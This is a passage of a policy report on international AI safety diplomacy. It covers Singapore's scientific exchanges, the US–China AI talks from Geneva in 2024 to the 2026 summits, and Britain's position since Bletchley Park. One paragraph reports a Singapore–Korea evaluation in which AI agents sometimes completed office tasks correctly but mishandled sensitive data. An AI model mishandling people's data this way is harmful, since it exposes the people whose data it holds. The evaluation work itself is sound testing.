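Singapore also gains more tangible benefits from hosting. The 2026 exchange fell in the same week as Asia Tech x Singapore, the government's annual technology summit. On the summit's opening day, Teo announced a scheme to accredit independent AI testers. OpenAI committed S$300 million to Singapore at the summit, tech360.tv reported, and Google DeepMind had already started hiring there. In August FAR.AI, an American safety research group whose chief executive had attended both exchanges, opened its first foreign office in Singapore. Its chief growth officer called Singapore "a natural home", according to FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026).

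OpenAI has many reasons to invest in a rich, stable city with good connections to the rest of Asia, so the exchange should not get credit for all of this. But the meeting supports a reputation that the government wants. Damazo-Santos (2025), in *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table*, described the country as having "quietly positioned itself as a neutral hub" for work on safety. According to the event page *AI Governance in Singapore*, a July 2025 report by Concordia AI presented the country as proof that small states can influence safety norms. Concordia AI is a partner in the exchange, so its praise is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

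These gains carry a risk for Singapore's role as host, because much of the new money and many of the new jobs come from American organisations, and a government that depends on them will find it harder to displease Washington. Singapore has also kept Chinese companies involved in its domestic work. Its May 2026 update to its governance framework for AI agents included case studies from Tencent, the accounting firm PwC and the American software company Workday, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. If Chinese firms stopped contributing to such documents, it would be an early sign that they no longer saw Singapore as open to both sides.

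### Few documented effects

One official aim of the first text, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* from the Singapore Conference on AI, was to "spur international research collaboration". There is little public evidence that it has done so between American and Chinese laboratories. At the second exchange, Teo welcomed offers of funding for research projects on the agreed priorities, but did not name the funders, amounts or projects. Singapore has set aside more than S$1 billion for public AI research between 2025 and 2030, including research on responsible AI. But this national plan has many other goals, and the government would probably have spent most of the money without the exchange.

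Shared tests are easier to find, but most belong to other programmes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a resource page from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes a joint test with the Korean institute. The two institutes gave AI agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks that involved sensitive data. Agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled the data, so checking only the result would have missed the problem. The work is useful, but it is little evidence of how rivals would cooperate, because these two governments already work together closely.

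Singapore was also running international tests before the first exchange. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reported that Singapore and other members of a network of safety institutes had tested models in ten languages for five kinds of harm, including violent crime and breaches of privacy. In 2024 Singapore organised a red-teaming challenge, in which people from across the region tried to make AI systems misbehave. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA officials, lists China among the countries involved. A second challenge in 2026 drew participants from 14 countries. Singapore had therefore brought Chinese and other Asian testers together before the exchange, which may help to explain why the exchange worked.

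The exchanges may also have created contacts. IMDA co-hosted a closed workshop for the companies that build the most advanced models, with a Beijing safety institute and a French one as advisers. AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop* records 52 attendees and lists the subjects as safety protocols, evaluation standards and crisis response. In January 2026 IMDA also supported a Concordia AI event whose programme included Shanghai AI Lab's risk management framework, according to SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*. People who have met at such events know whom to call after an accident. No such call is publicly known, but the companies would have reasons to keep one quiet.

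The text has reached policymakers mostly through Singapore. IMDA presented it during its 2025 technology summit (IMDA, *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025 Recap*, 2025), and IMDA officials recommended it to Southeast Asian governments as a common vocabulary. In 2026 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) took part in the exchange, and Teo said the UNDP was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the discussions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All of this is promotion by the host and its partners. A US or Chinese law or standard that cited the text would be much stronger evidence of its influence.

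### Objections and the organisers' replies

Agreement on research may be easier to reach than agreement on policy. Song and colleagues themselves wrote that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. If so, the lack of a shared research agenda is a smaller problem than developers' weak incentives. The exchange excludes policy, including incentives and accountability.

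Tegmark told AFP, in a report carried by The Star, that "the easiest way to get the political will is to do the nerd research." His example is nuclear winter, the severe global cooling that scientists predicted would follow a nuclear war, which Reagan and Gorbachev took seriously even though it had never happened. The example shows that research can reach leaders, but it is poor evidence that research persuaded them to limit their arsenals, because both had other reasons to do so. The scientists' agreement of 1958, moreover, lost its political value within months.

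Tegmark also thinks the incentives are better than they look. In *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025), he says that companies came to Singapore because they could discuss their safety concerns without giving away their "secret sauce", and that rival governments do not want disasters in each other's countries. His account explains why companies attend, but not why they would accept a costly safeguard that a competitor might skip.

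The choice of people is another reason for doubt. Seven of those named in 2026 work for the Future of Life Institute, more than for any other body except IMDA. The institute, whose president is Tegmark, focuses on threats to human survival, and it had people on the steering committee, the writing team and the secretariat. Agreement that AI safety needs more research is unsurprising from a group with such organisers. Staff of Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei also contributed, which makes the organisers' influence less of a worry, since these companies have no obvious interest in exaggerating the dangers of their own products. Even so, the exchange can show only that some well-informed people in both countries agree, not how common their views are.

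At the New Delhi summit, Teo warned that other Southeast Asian ministers might lose interest in such discussions if they felt too theoretical. Their voters were angry about abusive AI-generated images, and the ministers also needed help with cyber-attacks. The 2026 text gives more space to both problems. But its list of contributors includes no official from any other Southeast Asian government, even though Teo used the opening speech to ask for wider participation.

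### From hosting to proposing

In the autumn of 2026 Singapore began making its own proposals. On 24 September Tan Kiat How, a junior minister, told a forum on China that countries with different rules could still find common ground on evaluating AI systems and reporting incidents (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Two days later the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. According to Garekar (2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*), he thought it was too late to ask the United States and China for a pause, but that institutions to set safeguards and standards would be useful. These institutions might include a new international body, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

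Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a narrower proposal on 28 October, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. He suggested a pilot scheme for reporting serious AI incidents across borders, so that others could learn from a failure in one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

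Shared incident reporting is also among the priorities that Bengio and colleagues had published in July, so it is the best candidate for an idea that moved from the exchange into policy. The only evidence that it did is the order of events, and many people were discussing incident reporting by then, including the American and Chinese governments in their own talks.

In mediation researchers' terms, Singapore was moving from facilitation to formulation. A host that only invites scientists can count a meeting as a success if enough of them come, but a government that proposes a convention needs other governments to accept it, including the American one, which had sent no federal official to either exchange. The incident pilot requires less and would be easier to judge, because its value would depend on whether American and Chinese developers filed reports.

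## Case record: Geneva and the official US–China talks on AI

The American and Chinese governments have kept their talks on AI separate from meetings such as Singapore's. They held the first round in Geneva in May 2024 and left without an agreement. When they resumed official talks in 2026, they met in each other's countries without a neutral host.

### Seven hours in a Geneva hotel

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met on 14 May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) described seven hours of talks in a Geneva hotel, with about nine officials on each side.

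Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Its other members came from the science, industry and economic planning ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

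The two governments issued separate accounts and no joint text. The White House (2024) reported that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and wanted to keep lines of communication open. The Chinese foreign ministry called for the United Nations to lead the governance of AI and protested against American restrictions on China's AI sector. Geopolitechs, a website that translated the ministry's account, described it as showing "very limited consensus". Both governments accepted that AI brings opportunities as well as risks. Neither account mentions any Swiss contribution beyond the location.

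The delegations came to discuss different things. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to talk about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a similar account (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026), recalling that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

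Singer's contrast between technicians and diplomats is probably too simple. China's delegation included its science and industry ministries, and the American one included the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Each side had people who could have discussed the other's subject, but the two sides had no agreed agenda. Ryan Hass, a former American official who organised an earlier state visit by Xi, called the meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared in *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings. Most of the critical accounts come from Americans, however, and the Chinese foreign ministry described the exchange as professional and constructive.

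A more active host might have noticed the mismatch, perhaps by circulating a draft as Singapore does. But better preparation might only have revealed the deadlock sooner, because Swiss officials could not have changed either side's position. China wanted relief from export controls and, as Singer notes, the Biden administration refused to trade chips for safety promises.

### Why there was no second round

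Neither government has publicly explained why the Geneva talks did not continue. A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that talks on AI could not be fully separated from the rest of US–China relations and that export controls might derail them. The US presidential election was then less than six months away.

The two governments did keep negotiating on one subject, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi declared in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it would show that China differed from Moscow. Sullivan concedes that the Geneva meeting produced no significant results but credits it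 with identifying areas of risk that needed more work.

Both presidents were in Peru for the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), so neither had to ask for talks, and Peru did not act as a go-between.

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that it did not seem particularly interested. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalls Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials mocking the idea of AI safety. The change of government in Washington is therefore the best explanation for the lack of talks in 2025. It does not explain the lack of talks in the six months before Biden's last meeting with Xi, when the dispute over chips and the approaching election probably mattered more.

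### The talks of 2026

The Trump administration became interested in AI talks with China because of an AI model called Mythos. In spring 2026 its American developer, Anthropic, briefed the government on the model, which could find and exploit software weaknesses that experts had missed for decades. The Los Angeles Times reported alarm in both capitals and quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Sullivan said Washington had lacked interest, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

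Trump went to Beijing in mid-May, two years after the Geneva meeting. He and Xi agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The governments did not publicly settle its scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to focus on keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a race to the top on safety. The two sides could still have arrived with different agendas, as they had in Geneva.

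The two sides prepared more carefully this time. On 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on trade and AI. A photograph caption in The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) places the meeting at the headquarters of the American bank JPMorgan Chase. They discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Chinese state media called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, but it was only the first under Trump.

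Bessent and He had run the trade negotiations since 2025, so they already had a working relationship and did not need a third party to introduce them. But when the same officials negotiate about tariffs, chips and AI risks, it is harder to avoid exchanging chips for safety commitments, a bargain Singer had warned against in May.

At the Washington summit that followed, Trump and Xi created a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The governments again published separate texts, but this time they were nearly identical. Both texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". The White House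 also expected the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese government "in" November. In the Helsinki process, neutral diplomats had helped rivals find common wording, whereas here the two governments reached nearly identical wording without a neutral drafter.

The agreement left most practical questions open. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

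The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during that year's APEC summit. Bessent said on television the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The exact commitment is uncertain because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much smaller category. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes. The agreement covers more than the one reached in Peru, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but a minister's television interview is a much weaker record than a joint statement.

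Trump rejected global AI rules on the same day. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), based on notes by White House reporters, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle the technology. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, has "globalist" instead of "robust". If the Turkish version is right, Trump was objecting mainly to international rules, whereas "robust regulation" would also include strict domestic laws. Either way, he was willing to make a bilateral deal with Xi but opposed the kind of agreement a large international conference might try to produce.

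It is unclear whether officials held the planned November round of the new dialogue. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the sequence of meetings suggests

| Date | Place | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi | Agreement that government experts should meet |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials | No agreement |
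| November 2024 | Lima, Peru | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start an official dialogue |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Bessent and He | Discussion of an incident channel |
| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | Regular dialogue and incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account |

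Five of the seven meetings took place in the United States or China. Rivals that want to talk can evidently do so without a neutral host, as the Americans, British and Soviets did in Moscow in 1963. The table does not show that neutral ground makes talks less productive. The Geneva meeting was between mid-level officials who had no power to settle the dispute over chips, while presidents attended every meeting that produced an agreement. Both governments were also far more worried about AI in 2026 than they had been two years earlier.

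Supporters of hosts and unofficial dialogues can reply, with some evidence, that earlier meetings helped make later agreement possible. In May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, American and Chinese experts met privately in Thailand. Shanahan, a participant, told DefenseScoop (2024) that AI in nuclear command was one reason to hold such meetings. Six months later, Biden and Xi issued their statement on that subject. By 2026, Brookings had also run an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security for seven years.

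The dates count against the strongest version of this argument. If the nuclear statement took more than a year to negotiate, officials were already working on it in 2023, so the meeting in Thailand cannot have been its origin. The idea of an incident channel also predates Singapore's first scientific exchange by more than a year. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced at Woodside that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI. The second exchange opened on 18 May 2026, after the Beijing summit, so it could not have influenced the decision to start a dialogue.

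Singer thinks the 2026 talks had better prospects partly because Chinese researchers had begun to study extreme risks themselves. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. Contacts between scientists may have encouraged this work, but Chinese laboratories could also have learned a great deal from published research without meeting anyone. The speaker on ChinaTalk instead says Beijing's attitude changed because Chinese leaders saw the world looking to the two powers for leadership and found little risk in responding.

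Mythos explains the American decision to hold talks better than any meeting does. Officials who had dismissed the subject for more than a year changed course within weeks of seeing what the model could do. This is close to what Zartman's work on ripeness would predict. Unofficial dialogues may have given the officials better ideas once they decided to meet, but they seem unlikely to have caused the decision.

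Hass adds that progress in dialogues is "very jagged", with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing before a sudden advance. Geneva may have been one of those meetings. The Americans at least learned from it that they had to agree on an agenda first, a lesson Hass also drew in the summer of 2026. But one could credit almost any failed meeting with a later success in this way.

The case for hosts looks stronger in the period when the governments were not talking. Officials from the two countries held no round devoted to AI in the more than two years between the Geneva and New York meetings. Scientists and company staff met in Singapore during that time, as did members of several unofficial dialogues. In 2025, such meetings were almost the only talks taking place. Sullivan values them but insists that they cannot replace talks between governments.

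### What Geneva still offers

The two governments returned to Geneva in May 2025 to negotiate a truce, when each had imposed tariffs of more than 100% on the other's goods. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called the result the first joint statement on trade in many years. Later rounds that year took place in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Britain, Sweden and Spain all belong to NATO, so China was evidently willing to meet on the territory of American allies. The two sides moved most of their talks home only in 2026, when relations had improved. Third countries were useful to them while a visit to the other's capital would have been awkward, and the host's neutrality seems to have mattered much less.

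Geneva also hosts many UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and the disarmament research institute UNIDIR. At a UNIDIR conference there in June 2026, R. David Edelman of the Brookings dialogue shared a stage with Xiao Qian, a counterpart from Tsinghua. Edelman heard delegates call for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. He doubted that one organisation could fill that role. National governments already struggle to keep up with AI, and international organisations may be even slower. Companies develop most of the technology, but intergovernmental bodies usually exclude them.

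The UN held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created the dialogue the year before for all member states to discuss AI, and chose New York for the 2027 session, so even this role is not permanently Geneva's. The dialogue lets countries that have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing express their views, but it is a less promising place for those two to bargain. China has wanted the UN to lead on AI since at least the 2024 talks, whereas Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that Washington will resist any rules that such a forum proposes.

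Switzerland's own event, the Geneva AI Summit, will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in June 2027, with a budget of about 6 million francs. The government wants the summit to promote AI as a source of prosperity and to encourage its safe and responsible use. These aims are non-binding and broad enough for almost any government to accept.

The Swiss Federal Office of Communications did not name any invited states when it announced the plans in August 2026, so it is unclear whether American or Chinese officials will come, or how senior they would be. Before the summit, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can join a series of consultations called "Road to Geneva". Switzerland could use these to find out what Washington and Beijing are willing to discuss, which would address the main weakness of the 2024 meeting.

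Fabiola Gianotti, the government's delegate for the summit, will help recruit senior participants and develop possible initiatives. After ten years leading CERN, she knows how to keep scientists from many countries working together. She also knows the limits of such work, because CERN's member states let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse over the war in Ukraine in November 2024, while she was in charge.

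### Swiss neutrality since 2022

Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia four days after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Swiss government maintains that this is compatible with neutrality, since Switzerland sends no troops or weapons. Russia disagreed. In August 2022 it refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, a traditional form of good offices, because it no longer considered Switzerland neutral.

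China either did not draw this conclusion or did not act on it. Its officials came to Geneva to discuss AI in 2024 and trade in 2025, when the sanctions were already in force. A host can therefore lose one rival's consent and keep another's. But although China has good relations with Russia, it was not itself the target of the sanctions, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if Switzerland joined Western measures against China, such as controls on advanced chips.

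The United States put pressure on Switzerland for different reasons. In August 2025, three months after Geneva had hosted the trade talks with China, Washington imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, mainly because of the US trade deficit with Switzerland. The two governments agreed in November to reduce the rate to 15%, and Swiss companies promised large investments in the United States. Hosting the talks had evidently given Switzerland little protection. The tariff showed how much Washington could hurt the Swiss economy if it ever demanded that Switzerland take sides on AI, though it made no such demand in this case.

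Switzerland also chairs the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, and this role is less compatible with bridging. A Swiss minister spoke on the coalition's behalf at the UN dialogue in July. Neutrality does not prevent Switzerland from defending free expression, but China, which censors its internet heavily, is not a member of the coalition. Chinese officials could reasonably see the coalition's chair as a participant in the argument over how states should govern AI. This may not matter in a technical discussion of dangerous capabilities, but it would matter more if Switzerland tried to write a final declaration for the 2027 summit that mentioned surveillance or censorship.

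## Case record: the United Kingdom since the Bletchley Park summit

The United Kingdom is a NATO ally of the United States, so it was never neutral between Washington and Beijing. China still attended Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Since then, Britain has tied some of its AI policy more closely to America's, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants Britain to broker an agreement that includes both the United States and China.

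### The invitation to China

Rishi Sunak's government invited China to the summit in September 2023, when relations were poor, partly because a parliamentary researcher had been arrested under the Official Secrets Act. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, justified the invitation by pointing out that China was one of the leading nations in AI, as LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) reported. Leaving China out would also have been awkward because the summit was meant to advance internationally coordinated action on the most advanced models.

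Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. In a letter quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. She recalled that Oliver Dowden, as digital secretary, had ordered Huawei equipment out of Britain's 5G networks in 2020, partly over such concerns. Dowden, by then deputy prime minister, confirmed a week before the summit that China had accepted.

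Truss also wrote that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed at the summit. This would have been a serious objection to a treaty, but the summit's declaration was not binding and set no limits that China could break. China and the United States both signed it.

Chinese officials attended both days of the summit, but the organisers did not invite them to one meeting on the safety and security risks of AI, according to a commentary in the South China Morning Post. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called in his speech for global cooperation and open-source AI. This arrangement meant Britain could consult friendly governments separately without excluding their rival from the summit. China accepted this limited role, or at least did not stay away because of it.

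### The Paris statement

In February 2025, China signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, but Britain and the United States refused (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Britain had got China to sign a text at Bletchley Park fifteen months earlier.

A minister, Twycross (2025), later wrote to a member of the House of Lords with the official reasons for not signing the Paris statement. The government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

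Downing Street gave much the same reasons on the day and denied that its decision was connected to the American one, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). This account is open to doubt. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had called the United States an "unignorable force" the day before the refusal became public, while the text was still being negotiated. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

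But the two governments had different complaints, and the Law Gazette thought they had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". Britain said the statement did too little on security, whereas Vice-President JD Vance, speaking in Paris, warned against excessive precaution. American officials had reportedly disliked the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". Britain signed an agreement on sustainability at the same summit, which it probably would not have done if it were simply copying Washington. Most plausibly, British ministers had real but moderate doubts about the text, and the wish to avoid a public split with a new American administration made it easier to act on them.

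### From AI safety to AI security

Three days after the Paris summit, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would become the AI Security Institute. It would get a new team on criminal misuse and work with the defence ministry's research laboratory. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". AI Now (2025), an American research institute critical of the AI industry, instead saw a turn towards defence and national security.

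Ten days later, Kyle promised Parliament that the institute would share its research with Britain's allies, and said he wanted the democratic world to rally together to maintain its leadership in AI (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Beijing might mind these passages more than the institute's new name. But Kyle also said that the institute would test models from any country. Citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, he warned that models might become dangerous even without a malicious user, a danger that Chinese and Western scientists have been willing to discuss together.

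The testing could make Britain a more useful mediator by giving it the independent information that Fey and Ramsay's theorem requires. Many Chinese developers publish models for anyone to download, so the institute can study those without asking Beijing. But it needs American companies to cooperate if it is to test their models before release.

Washington has already interfered with that cooperation. Reuters, citing the Telegraph, reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release, but had reversed this decision by October 2026. If the Telegraph is right, one rival can cut off much of Britain's information about the most advanced systems. Beijing would then have reason to wonder what else Washington could stop Britain from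 learning or sharing.

### The technology deal and its troubles

The British and American governments signed a technology agreement at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, on 18 September 2025. In the *Memorandum of Understanding*, published by the White House, they planned to promote exports of American and British chips, data centres and models. The British institute and its American counterpart would work together on testing standards, study the most advanced models and exchange staff. The text does not mention China, but the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) that the agreement could be seen as helping the two countries outpace China.

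The agreement is not legally binding, and it takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal. This condition made it easy for Washington to use the agreement as leverage. In December 2025 the United States stalled it over British digital regulation and food standards, according to ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). Britain had also just decided to keep its 2% digital services tax on the revenue that large search, social media and marketplace companies earn from British users. A British official said "We'll stand our ground," according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*.

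Talks resumed in February 2026, but the tax and online safety rules were still unresolved in late October (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). Companies had promised £31 billion of investment alongside the deal and have since abandoned some of it.

Britain's position on American technology companies softened in 2026. Days before Burnham became prime minister that year, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target these companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In August, after Washington had threatened 100% tariffs over digital services taxes, his government said it was willing to discuss Britain's. Ventura (2026) called this a concession in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*.

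These disputes were about trade and regulation, and they give no sign that Washington asked Britain to stop talking to Beijing about AI. But they show that American threats can change a British government's position on matters it cares about, though slowly. Britain would find it hard to ignore a similar threat over AI talks with China.

### Contacts with Beijing in 2026

Britain was improving its relations with China at the same time. The then prime minister, Keir Starmer, visited Beijing in January 2026, where Premier Li Qiang named AI as one of several industries for cooperation, according to the China-Britain Business Council (CBBC, 2026). The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee lists deals on services, organised crime, food safety and health among the agreements from the visit.

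Safety came up more directly in June, when Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper went to Beijing and Shenzhen. Birbeck's *Businesses welcome UK foreign secretary's south China visit* (2026) reports that Cooper told a business group the two sides had discussed "the need to look at stronger governance" for AI, including through the United Nations. AI safety was probably a minor subject in Beijing. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India* describes the political meetings there as mainly about the Strait of Hormuz, Iran, Ukraine and other crises, and reports that Cooper pushed for cooperation on AI safety in Shenzhen, where she met technology companies. The Chinese government's account (2026) mentions AI in a list with finance, energy and climate change.

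Burnham asked for a call with Xi Jinping soon after taking office. Xi spoke of technology and finance as areas for closer cooperation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Xi and Burnham* (2026).

The tone changed in November, after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that such claims would "damage the UK's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance" (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026). This is the most direct Chinese criticism of Britain's role in AI diplomacy in the record. Mao was objecting to an accusation of hacking, so a neutral state that published the same prediction might have received a similar answer.

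### How far Britain has moved towards Washington

Besides the technology deal and the Pax Silica declaration, Britain signed a 2026 statement by nearly three dozen economies supporting "pro-innovation" AI regulation. India also signed the declaration and the statement, according to ANI's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026), so signing them does not distinguish Britain from a non-aligned host. A new partnership between the British and American defence ministries is stronger evidence of alignment. It covers AI and autonomous systems that the two countries' forces can use together, including at sea and in the air, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

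However, the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) lists Kat Lyness, an employee of the AI Security Institute, as a contributor. The US government sent nobody, so Britain was not following its example. But sending one official to a technical meeting is a small commitment. Kyle's use of the *International AI Safety Report* is also modest evidence, because it shows only that the government took the report seriously in early 2025.

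Burnham's campaign for international rules is harder to reconcile with a drift towards Washington. In September 2026 he asked the UN General Assembly to support "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced AI, hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* described the two leaders as on a collision course.

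Other explanations fit parts of the record better than loyalty to Washington does. Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, and Starmer's government hoped that AI would raise economic growth, largely with American investment, which accounts for the technology deal. *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Kyle, by then business secretary, suggested a similar partnership with the European Union. The desire for growth would explain both deals, whereas a government that mainly wanted to please Washington would have had less reason to approach Brussels.

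Ministers may also have become more worried about the risks. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. The AI Security Institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Growing concern about security can explain both the institute's new emphasis and the campaign for global rules.

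American policy also changed. In 2023 Britain could lead international work on AI safety and still agree with Washington, because the Biden administration supported such work. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, Britain sometimes had to choose between the two. It ended up on the American side in Paris but not at the United Nations.

### An ally as honest broker

Burnham told the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker" and, in the same speech, called it America's closest ally. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the defence partnership came with the speech. On Kydd's account of trust, Britain's closeness to the United States makes its assurances about that country harder for Beijing to believe, and the partnership adds to the problem. Britain's public disagreement with Trump over global rules may reduce this problem a little.

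Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to reach an agreement on AI. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Washington and Beijing have already started on the first two in their own talks. Independent checks would be a bigger commitment, and Trump's opposition to global rules makes American agreement unlikely. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) writes that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of both powers.

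The Bletchley Park summit showed that a host need not be neutral to bring the United States and China to an AI meeting. It does not show how much an alliance hinders a host, because nobody knows whether China would have sent more senior officials, or agreed to more, in a neutral country. Britain has not held a second AI summit at home, so China's willingness to attend one after the decisions of 2025 is untested. London did host a round of the 2025 trade talks after the Paris refusal and the institute's change of name, so neither had made the city unacceptable to Beijing.

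The G20 will also be an imperfect test of Britain's role as a go-between. China and the United States are both members and the presidency rotates, so both can attend without accepting Britain in that role. It would be stronger evidence if Chinese officials negotiated over a British draft on AI, or attended a separate British meeting that they were free to refuse.

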